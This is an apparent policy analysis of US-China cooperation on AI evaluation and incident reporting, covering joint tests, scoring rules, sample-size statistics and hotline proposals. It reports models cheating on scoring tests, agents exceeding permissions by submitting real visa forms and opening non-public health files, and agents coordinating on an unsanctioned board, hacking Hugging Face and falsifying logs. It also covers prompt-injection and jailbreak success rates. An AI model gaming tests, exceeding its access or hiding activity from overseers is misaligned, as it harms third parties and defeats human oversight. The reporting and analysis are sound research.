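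In the part that Singapore led, two models worked as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked for help with fraud or for private information. Others were harmless but contained planted instructions meant to hijack the agent. One model behaved safely in about 46 per cent of tasks on average, and the other in about 23 per cent. On the tasks with planted instructions, both models behaved more safely in Farsi than in English. The Canadian reviewers suspected that the models were too weak in Farsi to carry out the instructions, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

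Two AI judges were compared with human reviewers, and one disagreed with them on about 23 per cent of cases and the other on about 28 per cent, according to the summary in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The judges were more lenient than the reviewers in most languages, but both were stricter in Mandarin. If the same thing happened in a Chinese–American test, the judges would make a model look more dangerous in Mandarin than human reviewers found it.

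The British-led part of the exercise tested how well models could hack. Testers from Britain, Australia and the European Union's AI Office agreed on a common set-up, with ten attempts at each task, and then changed one setting at a time. Rewording the prompts and removing individual tools made no significant difference, and doubling the text limit brought almost no extra successes. The choice of benchmark mattered most. The way testers count attempts would also have mattered. On one benchmark, a model solved 45 of the 79 tasks on some attempts but not others, so a tester who counts any success in ten tries would give it a much higher score than one who takes the average.

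Some failures were the testers' fault. The instructions for one task told the agent to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of its ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of a faulty test environment in 13 per cent of one model's failures and 40 per cent of the other's. In the report's statistical analysis, Model E gets worse as the temperature rises and Model F is unaffected, but the summary of findings swaps the two models. UK AISI repeats the summary's version.

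The network changed its methods between exercises, using one AI judge in the second and two in the third. In the third, it kept the judges' verdicts out of the human reviewers' sheets so that the reviewers would make up their own minds. It also rewrote the judges' instructions, which had at first described only failures, to say what counted as a success.

### What rivals could copy

A Chinese and an American laboratory could repeat the first exercise almost immediately. Each would run a published maths benchmark on Llama and on a Chinese open-weight model, then compare code and transcripts with the other until their scores matched. Neither would reveal much, and they would find out whether their staff can work together.

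The allies had an easier time because little depended on who came out ahead. Their later reports do not show which model got which score. When debugging raised Singapore's figure by six points, no company gained or lost a market. But if American testers found a bug after seeing the results, and fixing it raised an American model's score, their Chinese colleagues would wonder whether the Americans would have looked as hard for a bug that lowered it. The two sides would therefore have to settle the method before the first run and agree on how to correct errors. The teams in the first exercise reached a similar view, and discussed registering methods in advance and agreeing on how to report negative results.

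Debugging also requires testers to read transcripts, which a sealed test would prevent. They could partly solve this by debugging the code on harmless public questions, then using the same code on the secret ones.

The network's written guide is less helpful for the tests rivals are most likely to dispute. It excludes jailbreaks and other attacks on safeguards, and it refers testers of agents to other documents. Members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide also builds on a draft by NIST, CAISI's parent body. NIST (2026) wrote that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. Chinese scholars such as Cai Cuihong want a framework that the United States has not written alone, so Beijing would probably ask for a new text or substantial changes to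 this one.

### How far one choice can move a score

Two teams can agree on everything a model did and still report very different results. In June 2026 METR (2026), an American non-profit that tests frontier models, published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "50 per cent time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions to expose the contents of the secret scoring tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

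METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting the attempts that involved cheating as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, but also removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

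The choice also affects the ranking. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, Sol was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos at 11.3 hours. At 270 hours, it would have been far ahead of both. METR's usual rule makes sense for measuring whether a model can do its assigned work. It is less suitable for judging how dangerous a model is, because breaking into the scoring system is itself a form of hacking. Rivals would have to choose a rule before they knew which country's model it favoured, and would be wise to publish the number of cheating attempts next to the score.

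A Chinese laboratory would struggle to check METR's work, which relied on OpenAI giving it access to the model's raw reasoning and to a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. OpenAI also reviewed METR's post before publication, though METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

The harness can matter as much as the scoring rule. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to work out without instructions. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on it with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tests every company's models with its Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It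 keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work.

With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even when the testers set its reasoning effort to "none". With the Standard harness, it never scored above 62.7 per cent at any reasoning effort. Before Astra's release, OpenAI had reported a similar effect in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

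Both of Astra's scores are correct. The Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, and the Provider Adapter gives a better idea of what Astra can do in a product built for it. But comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. OpenAI used the 99.9 per cent figure from the Provider Adapter when it launched Astra, and news coverage compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that harness. TNW admitted in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch story had made this comparison. A government could create the same false gap between countries by testing domestic models with their developers' own harnesses and foreign ones with a plain harness.

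Agreeing on a method doesn't help if the tasks are faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks in which a model has to repair real software and automatic tests check the repair. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. In at least 59.4 per cent of them, the tests were flawed and rejected correct solutions. Some required details that the task description never mentioned. The audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training, which would raise their scores, while the faulty tests lowered them. Two laboratories using the same harness could therefore have obtained the same wrong score. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Rivals would need to check the tasks together, or at least let a third party check them, before arguing about anyone's results.

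### How many tasks a ranking needs

Even with a sound test, a small gap between two models may be due to luck. Suppose each model attempts 200 tasks, and one solves 60 per cent while the other solves 55. The 200 tasks are a sample of those the testers might have written, and a different sample would have given somewhat different scores. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a model that solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or about 3.46 percentage points for the first model and 3.52 for the second.

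To get the standard error of the gap, the testers add the squares of these two figures and take the square root:

√(3.46² + 3.52²) ≈ 4.9 points

The 5-point gap is hardly larger than its standard error. Its 95 per cent confidence interval, the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from about −5 to +15 points, so the result doesn't support ranking one model above the other, and the lower-scoring model may well be the better one. If the two were equally good, a test like this would still produce a gap of at least 5 points about three times in ten.

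With 750 tasks and the same two scores, the standard error would fall to about 2.55 points and the interval would just exclude zero. Testers planning a comparison need more tasks than that, because the gap they observe may be smaller than the real one. If the models really differ by 5 points, a test with 750 tasks will detect the difference only about half the time. Detecting it four times out of five takes about 1,530 tasks.

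This calculation treats the two scores as independent. When both models attempt the same tasks, testers can do better by comparing them task by task, because tasks that both solve or both fail give no evidence of which model is better. Suppose the first model alone solves 15 per cent of the tasks and the second alone solves 10 per cent. The gap is still 5 points, but its standard error on 200 tasks falls to about 3.5 points, which is still too large to support a ranking. About 380 tasks would now be enough for the interval to exclude zero, and testers would need about 780 to detect a real difference of this size four times out of five.

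Running each task several times reduces the variation from the model's randomness, but it cannot make up for having too few tasks. In the network's hacking tests, the uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

When two laboratories run the same tasks on the same model, luck in the choice of tasks affects both scores equally. A gap of 5 points is therefore harder to attribute to chance than the same gap between two models. It may well come from a difference in the set-up, as it did with the maths problems.

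### How states recognise each other's security certificates

Governments already accept each other's test results for ordinary security products. The Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. About 30 countries have agreed to recognise each other's certificates under the standard, so a manufacturer can have a product tested in one country and sell it as certified in the others.

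The manufacturer first writes a document listing the threats the product should resist, often following a profile for that type of product. A licensed laboratory then tests the product against this document. A national certification body checks the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. Some members issue certificates and others only accept them. Experts from other members periodically examine each issuing body and observe some of its evaluations directly.

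The standard has seven assurance levels. A higher level means that evaluators have examined the product more thoroughly, but not necessarily that it is more secure. At level 1 they mostly check that the product works as its documents claim, while level 7 requires a formal mathematical analysis of its design. Members used to recognise certificates up to level 4. In 2014 they lowered the general limit to level 2, but kept recognition up to level 4 for products tested against detailed profiles that members had developed with industry. They wanted results that different laboratories could compare and reproduce. A smaller group of European countries recognises higher levels for smart cards and similar devices.

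China and Russia are outside the arrangement. China has adopted the standard's text as a national standard but runs its own certification system. Chinese companies can still obtain certificates from member countries, and in 2020 Spain certified a Huawei 5G base station. That year the American telecoms regulator formally designated Huawei a national security threat. The regulator objected to the company and its ties to the Chinese state, which a product test does not examine. Members can also refuse to recognise a certificate if recognising it would conflict with their own laws, particularly where a product would handle classified information.

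The United States and China have never accepted each other's certificates for firewalls, so they are a long way from accepting them for AI safety. Two features of the arrangement could still be useful to them. Members give each other's certificates more recognition where they have specified the test more precisely, which suggests starting with a single narrow test rather than a general verdict that a model is "safe". Members also send experts to watch evaluations. American and Chinese testers could do this with public test questions long before either side was ready to rely on the other's results.

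### Benchmarks that both countries already use

Chinese and American developers already report scores on many of the same benchmarks, including SWE-bench, which researchers at Princeton University created. In the network's third exercise, nine governments and institutions from outside China took 31 of their tasks on fraud and sensitive information from Agent-SafetyBench, a test set built at Tsinghua University. They needed no agreement with Beijing because the test set was already public.

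Researchers from the two countries have also built benchmarks together. Tsinghua worked with Ohio State University and the University of California, Berkeley, on AgentBench, a 2023 test of how well models act as agents, which measures ability more than safety. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, has used published benchmarks to compare Chinese and American models for risks such as help with hacking and biological weapons. The two governments have not announced a joint benchmark, and CAISI chooses for itself which benchmarks to use on Chinese models.

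The most developed common test, MLPerf, measures how fast computers train and run AI models. Google, the Chinese company Baidu and several American universities helped to start it in 2018, and American and Chinese companies have used it to show how fast their machines are. In its "closed" division everyone must use an equivalent model under the same rules, while the "open" division allows more changes. Competitors can examine each other's entries before publication. MLCommons, the association that now runs MLPerf, also produces a safety benchmark called AILuminate, which supplied 400 of the prompts in the network's second exercise.

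Rivals would find held-out tests much harder to check than these published ones. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a held-out set of 600 chemistry questions. CAISI, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, worked on it with the American company Scale AI. A Chinese laboratory that doubted a DualChem score could not repeat the test unless someone gave it the questions or ran them for it.

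## Reporting an AI incident to a rival and reproducing it

Two laboratories can delay a joint test until they agree on the method, but an incident happens without warning and often goes unnoticed at first. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case from May and August 2026, when Anthropic was testing a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of an American visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it, 20 times in all. The department processed none of the applications. According to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), Anthropic told the department about them on 8 October, more than four months after the first submission.

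If the form had been on a Chinese ministry's website, Anthropic would have had to notice what the model had done and tell Washington before Beijing got a warning. American officials would then have had to judge the incident serious enough to pass on, and find someone in Beijing to tell. Engineers on both sides would want to reproduce the behavior, because otherwise it is hard to know whether a fix works. Each country has only some of what this requires.

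### Noticing an incident and reporting it at home

American companies have often disclosed such episodes weeks or months late, and some only after independent researchers had found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a company was slow to notice an episode or slow to admit it.

Chinese developers of open-weight models have a harder problem. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that once developers publish a model's weights, they see much less of how people use or misuse it. Anyone can run a copy of Kimi on their own computers, and Moonshot AI may have no record of what it does there. The first sign of trouble may come from abroad. Brown (2026) reports in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* that, according to Bessent,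 Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. If so, Anthropic was better placed to notice than most people in China.

No federal law specifically requires an American AI company to tell the government about a safety incident, and bills to require it have stalled in Congress. Some states have their own laws. California's, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report incidents within 15 days, but a loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is injured, so the visa forms would probably not qualify.

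On 9 October the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which Trump had created five days earlier to coordinate AI policy, announced that companies must disclose incidents and repair the harm. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported the announcement. The force called disclosure a national security obligation, but its demand has no statute behind it, and Aydogan notes that the force named no penalties or means of enforcement. About a week later, MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reported that the force was still considering mandatory reporting rules. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of technology, is designing the reporting process, and in mid-November the force was still discussing national standards for it. The force's recommendations are due in early February 2027.

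China made reporting compulsory earlier. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists China and the European Union as the only jurisdictions that required it for general-purpose AI by July 2025. Since November 2025, Chinese rules have given network operators four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident, or one hour if they run critical infrastructure, compared with California's 15 days. But the cybersecurity rules apply mainly to the operator of the damaged network, and may not cover a developer whose AI agent damaged someone else's network.

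In China, the difficulty comes after the report arrives. Lee and Hedlin write that the internet regulator, the industry ministry, the science ministry, the state planning commission and other bodies share oversight of AI. Research institutes employ many of the most experienced technical people but cannot inspect a company's internal records, which is another example of the gap Xiao describes between expertise and authority. The American testers at CAISI have closer ties to companies but a small budget, which Lee and Hedlin put at $15 million a year, against nearly $90 million for its British counterpart.

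### What would count as an incident

Experts who spoke to VOA suggested very different thresholds for a warning. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on failures that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that forces a hospital to close. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She says word should quickly reach both countries' leaders if an incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

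*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a paper by Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, offers the fullest definition. They define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. They exclude slow deterioration in a model's performance, and also attacks clearly attributable to a state, which they would handle elsewhere.

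Applied to three imaginary incidents on Chinese systems, these triggers give different answers.

| Trigger for a warning | An agent submits visa forms | An agent opens non-public health files | An agent shuts down a hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access (Triolo) | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Serious physical or economic harm (Chan) | No | Unlikely | Yes |
| Urgent, large-scale response needed (Karson and Koh) | No | Unlikely | Probably |
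| Critical infrastructure, for leaders' attention (Sisson) | No | No | Possibly |

When Bessent first described the American proposal in September, it covered incidents that could threaten national security, as ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reported. An official could read that phrase to include all three examples or only the last.

A low threshold would produce many messages about small failures, each revealing something about a company's models to the rival. With a high threshold, the line might go unused for years, and the people at each end would have no practice when they needed it. Karson and Koh try to avoid this by supplementing urgent warnings with regular exchanges outside emergencies. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, similarly distinguishes continuous sharing of safety knowledge from formal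 notice of a qualifying incident. The governments could combine the experts' triggers in the same way, with technical staff exchanging notes on any unauthorised access across the border, officials hearing about serious harm, and leaders hearing about threats to nuclear systems.

### Who would pick up the phone

The two presidents had already agreed on an incident channel when Bessent gave Axios the interview that Brown reported on 3 October. Bessent said he planned to propose a notification process for when something goes wrong with AI, and he thought Beijing would agree. His talks with He Lifeng had covered uncontrolled agents and non-state actors who might use AI for cyber or biological attacks. By 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds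 Remain Unclear* (2026). After the Shenzhen meeting Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details.

Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end, with technical help from CAISI, and the foreign ministry run the Chinese end with the Cyberspace Administration. They prefer civilian agencies because the military lines have a poor record. Calls on the defence telephone link require 48 hours' notice. Chinese officials did not answer calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline after American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001.

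Senator Maria Cantwell wants a channel with China modelled on the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, according to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China*. Washington and Moscow set up that hotline after the Cuban missile crisis frightened both governments. Before then, Soviet diplomats in Washington had been sending their messages by telegraph runner, according to Lawfare. American leaders used the hotline during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). The two countries added permanent centres for exchanging nuclear notices in 1987 and extended the centres' work to cyber incidents in 2013.

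In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren instead use the regular talks between the U.S. and Chinese navies and air forces about encounters at sea as a precedent. They argue that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides gain something. The talks have a mixed record, though, since China cancelled them in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan.

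Triolo says both governments first need domestic rules requiring major companies to report serious incidents. Karson and Koh agree that domestic reporting is weak but would set up the channel now, because negotiating one takes time. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* is closer to Triolo's view. It warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and define thresholds, leaders will produce "a channel rather than a process".

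### Eighty-four days in Australia

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on an Australian government health data portal. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. Australia is an American ally, and OpenAI could contact its government directly. If the portal had belonged to China, the report might have gone through a channel between Washington and Beijing.

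A reporting channel could not have carried news of the incident before August, because nobody at OpenAI knew about it. Depending on which day in August OpenAI found out, between 44 and 74 of the 84 days had already passed. A reporting duty and a channel could have shortened only the remaining 10 to 40 days, which is less than half the delay. Better monitoring inside the company could have shortened the delay more.

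A channel could have helped more if the victims had noticed first. If Chinese technicians had found the traces in late June, they would have seen an unknown agent reading government health files, perhaps from an American address, and had reason to suspect espionage. Through a channel, Beijing could have sent Washington the time of the access, the address and the file names, and asked whether an American company recognised them. OpenAI could then have searched its records for a known event, which is much easier than checking everything its agents had done for something odd. An answer might have come within days. The channel would have to carry questions as well as warnings, and officials in Washington would need a way to get a prompt answer from the company.

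American officials would often learn less by asking Beijing the same question. If the agent ran on a downloaded copy of a Chinese model, the developer would have no records to search, and Beijing could truthfully reply that it did not know who was responsible. The two sides could still use the channel to compare what they had seen.

Victims will also have to be willing to come forward. In November the White House task force discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-driven attacks without fear of legal consequences. The 2015 law that protects companies when they monitor their networks and share threat information was due to expire in December, according to CNA.

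### Making the failure happen again

To reproduce an incident, testers need the exact version of the model, its instructions, its tools and permissions, and the state of whatever it was working on. In the visa case, they would have to make the practice form fail in the same way. They would also need a convincing copy of the State Department's website, so that the model would not file more applications with the real one.

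They would then have to run the test many times. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 runs, a laboratory needs about 3,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure at least once, because the chance of seeing no failures in that many runs is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 per cent. Similarly, if a repaired model completed 3,000 runs without a failure, testers could be fairly confident only that the failure rate had fallen below one in 1,000.

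An American laboratory could try to reproduce an incident involving a Chinese open-weight model as soon as Beijing sent it the instructions and settings. If the incident involved an unreleased American model, a Chinese laboratory could not run the test itself. The developer or CAISI would have to run it and show the results, and Chinese officials would have to decide how much to trust those results. In an emergency they might not need a reproduction, because the owner of a damaged network mostly wants to know which systems the agent reached, whether it left anything behind and whether it has stopped.

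The attack on Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, shows how much outside investigators can find out when a company opens its records. OpenAI agents broke into the platform between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test of hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably behind it. In an independent investigation published on 26 August, METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

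METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. This conclusion is less certain than the counts, because investigators have to infer an agent's aim from what it wrote and did. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, so investigators could not trust every record.

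This kind of investigation would not satisfy a hostile government that suspected a person had ordered the attack. To rule out such an order, investigators would have to show that the records were complete, and OpenAI kept many of them itself. If the target had been Chinese, Beijing would have had to rely on an American non-profit examining an American company's files. The four days before OpenAI recognised the agents as its own would also have been much more dangerous.

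### How countries investigate air accidents together

Governments have long investigated each other's aircraft accidents under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation. Under the annex, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents. Investigators do not assign blame or liability, though courts and police can still do so in separate proceedings.

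The country where the aircraft crashed leads the investigation. It must promptly notify the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft. Each may send a representative to examine the wreckage, see the evidence and comment on the draft report. Investigators should produce a preliminary report within 30 days and, if possible, a final one within a year. The annex also restricts the release of cockpit recordings, because pilots who fear prosecution may stop speaking freely.

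The United States and China have worked together under these rules. In March 2022 a Boeing 737 flown by China Eastern Airlines crashed in southern China, killing all 132 people on board. China led the investigation. American investigators took part because the aircraft was American, and their laboratory in Washington helped recover data from the flight recorders. In May the Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the American assessment, that someone in the cockpit had apparently put the plane into its dive on purpose. The Chinese regulator had released a short preliminary report in April, but it published no final report in the next three years. The rules gave American experts access to the evidence when relations were bad, but did not prevent a leak or get the full findings published.

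AI incidents would fit the annex less well. The country investigating a crash usually has the wreckage, but a country whose network was damaged in an AI incident has only its own logs, and the best evidence is on the developer's computers in the other country. Boeing also sells the same aircraft to airlines worldwide, so the United States and China both gain when investigators find a fault in one. But an unreleased American model isn't used in China, and its developer would worry about what Chinese investigators might learn from it. The two governments could most easily copy the list of who must be told about an accident and the separation of the technical inquiry from any question of punishment.

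### What South Africa got for its warning

South African scientists reported a new variant of the coronavirus to the World Health Organization on 24 November 2021 and announced it publicly the next day. By that evening, Britain had decided to suspend flights from South Africa and five neighbouring countries. On 26 November, the WHO named the variant Omicron, and the European Union and the United States announced restrictions too.

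The South African government complained that the bans amounted to punishing the country for its advanced genomic sequencing. The bans also came too late to keep the variant out. Dutch health officials later found it in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa's report. Britain took the last southern African countries off its list in mid-December, and the United States lifted its ban at the end of the month.

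The governments that imposed the bans had little information and wanted time to learn how dangerous the variant was. Even so, a country that saw what happened might hesitate to report so quickly. South Africa's scientists kept reporting, and in April 2022 they announced two more sub-variants. But scientists benefit professionally from announcing a discovery, while a company that reports a runaway agent may get no benefit, face an investigation and lose customers.

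A government that received an AI warning would face a similar choice. It might have good reason to block traffic from the agent for a few days. But banning all of the developer's products would penalise the company that reported the fault, while others with the same fault might go unnoticed.

### Accident, attack or excuse

A report of an accident can reveal how capable a model is. War on the Rocks lists reluctance to disclose capabilities among the obstacles to AI arms control, and a channel for reporting incidents would face the same obstacle. If an American company reported that an agent had escaped from a sealed test environment, Chinese officials would learn that some American model could do that. When an agent has broken into a Chinese system, Chinese technicians can already study what it did, and they mainly learn from the warning whose agent it was. They would learn far more from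 a report of a failure that never left the company's computers, which is a reason to confine compulsory warnings to incidents that reach the other country.

Beijing also suspects that the talks serve another purpose. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a warning from a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise. Bessent's remarks about Kimi will not have eased that suspicion, because in the same interview he used the incident to argue that Chinese models were powerful and lacked guardrails.

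The opposite worry is that a government could carry out an attack and then call it an accident. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, thinks it is unclear how either side would assure the other that an attack wasn't deliberate if agents got into sensitive infrastructure. A warning would be more believable if it arrived before the victim noticed the intrusion and listed the systems the agent had reached, so that the victim could check the list against its own logs. It would also be more believable if the intrusion stopped at the time the sender gave. None of this would rule out espionage, because a spy who had already copied the files would lose little by apologising. A government that received such a warning would still have to investigate, but it could fix the vulnerability sooner and might wait before retaliating.

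## Judging a government's test of a rival's model

When a government publishes what it has found in a rival's models, readers have to decide how far to believe it. CAISI has published at least five such reports on Chinese models. The first appeared in September 2025, and Britain's AI Security Institute co-wrote the fifth, published in July 2026.

### What the White House asked for

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 required CAISI to study Chinese frontier models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", and to publish evaluations where appropriate. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' committee on the Chinese Communist Party, quotes this instruction in a letter to the Commerce Secretary. The press release for the first report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, lists wider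 tasks. CAISI must assess the capabilities of American and "adversary" AI, the spread of foreign models, the state of international competition, and any security flaws or foreign influence in adversaries' systems.

The plan named the country and one suspected fault before anyone had run a test. CAISI asked American models the same questions, which allows a comparison, but the questions covered only Beijing's talking points. The plan also directed federal agencies to buy language models only from developers whose systems are free of ideological bias, yet it did not call for CAISI to publish tests of American models for such bias.

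### DeepSeek, September 2025

CAISI tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built with universities and other federal agencies. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) notes that the testers ran DeepSeek's weights on their own machines. The results therefore describe the models that anyone can download, and do not show how DeepSeek's own app filters answers or handles users' data.

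CAISI reprinted many of the capability scores in December 2025, in its report on Kimi K2 Thinking. They are percentages of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | Skill | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Hacking | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybench | Hacking | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
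| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU | Knowledge in several languages | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 |
| GPQA | Science | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 | Maths | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Maths | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

GPT-5 beat V3.1 on all eight benchmarks, by a wide margin in hacking and by less than a point on MMLU-Pro. But V3.1 beat Opus 4 on three and gpt-oss, the only American model in the group that a company could download, on six.

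CAISI found that GPT-5-mini, a small and cheap American model, cost on average 35 per cent less than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* says that the technical report explains the choice of model and acknowledges limits to the comparison. The press release omits those limits and says that DeepSeek's models cost more than "comparable U.S. models", although the comparison used only one U.S. model.

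The security results were much worse for DeepSeek. Agents built on R1-0528, its most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow planted instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. The ratio doesn't show how often this happened. It could mean 60 per cent against 5, which would concern a purchasing office, or 1.2 per cent against 0.1, which would not. Ticong gives one of the underlying rates, for the older R1, which tried to send out login codes in 37 per cent of tests, compared with 4 per cent for the American models.

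These rates also depend on how hard the attackers try. In an earlier exercise, NIST staff tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an American model that was among the best at resisting hijacking. The strongest existing attack worked 11 per cent of the time, while the strongest one that red-teamers wrote for the exercise worked 81 per cent of the time.

With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. The press release gives one combined figure for the American models, so a company that wants to run a model on its own computers cannot tell from it how gpt-oss did.

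The last test measured how far models' answers agreed with Chinese Communist Party narratives. The testers attached a list of the Party's talking points to each question, and a model's score was the average share of the list that its answers agreed with. If a list has 20 points and the answer agrees with one of them, it scores 5 per cent. The press release reports that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading narratives as the American ones. According to Ticong, V3.1 scored 5 per cent in English and 12 per cent in Chinese, and the American models scored 2 to 3 per cent. V3.1's score was therefore about twice as high as theirs in English and four to six times as high in Chinese.

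Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick drew broader conclusions in the press release, saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that this weakness shows why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The hijacking and jailbreak results support a warning about three DeepSeek models, but not about foreign AI in general, because CAISI had tested no French or Canadian models and none from other Chinese companies. The release also lists adoption among the areas where DeepSeek lags, but on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, V3.1 received about 25 per cent more queries in its first four weeks than the American open-weight model had in its first month, according to Ticong. Readers abroad noticed the tone as well as the scores, and South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025)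 highlighted the phrase "adversary AI".

### Four later reports

CAISI's December 2025 report on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was short and much drier. CAISI called Kimi the most capable Chinese model so far but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Most of the scores support that assessment, but on CVE-Bench Kimi solved 50.5 per cent of tasks, compared with 36.7 per cent for V3.1. On the narrative test, Kimi scored about 26 per cent in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very little in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had enlarged the set of questions and talking points, and it warned readers not to compare these figures with September's.

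In May 2026 CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged the American frontier by about eight months. The agency now had a method for putting many benchmarks on one scale, which it borrowed from the statistics of school exams. The method gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

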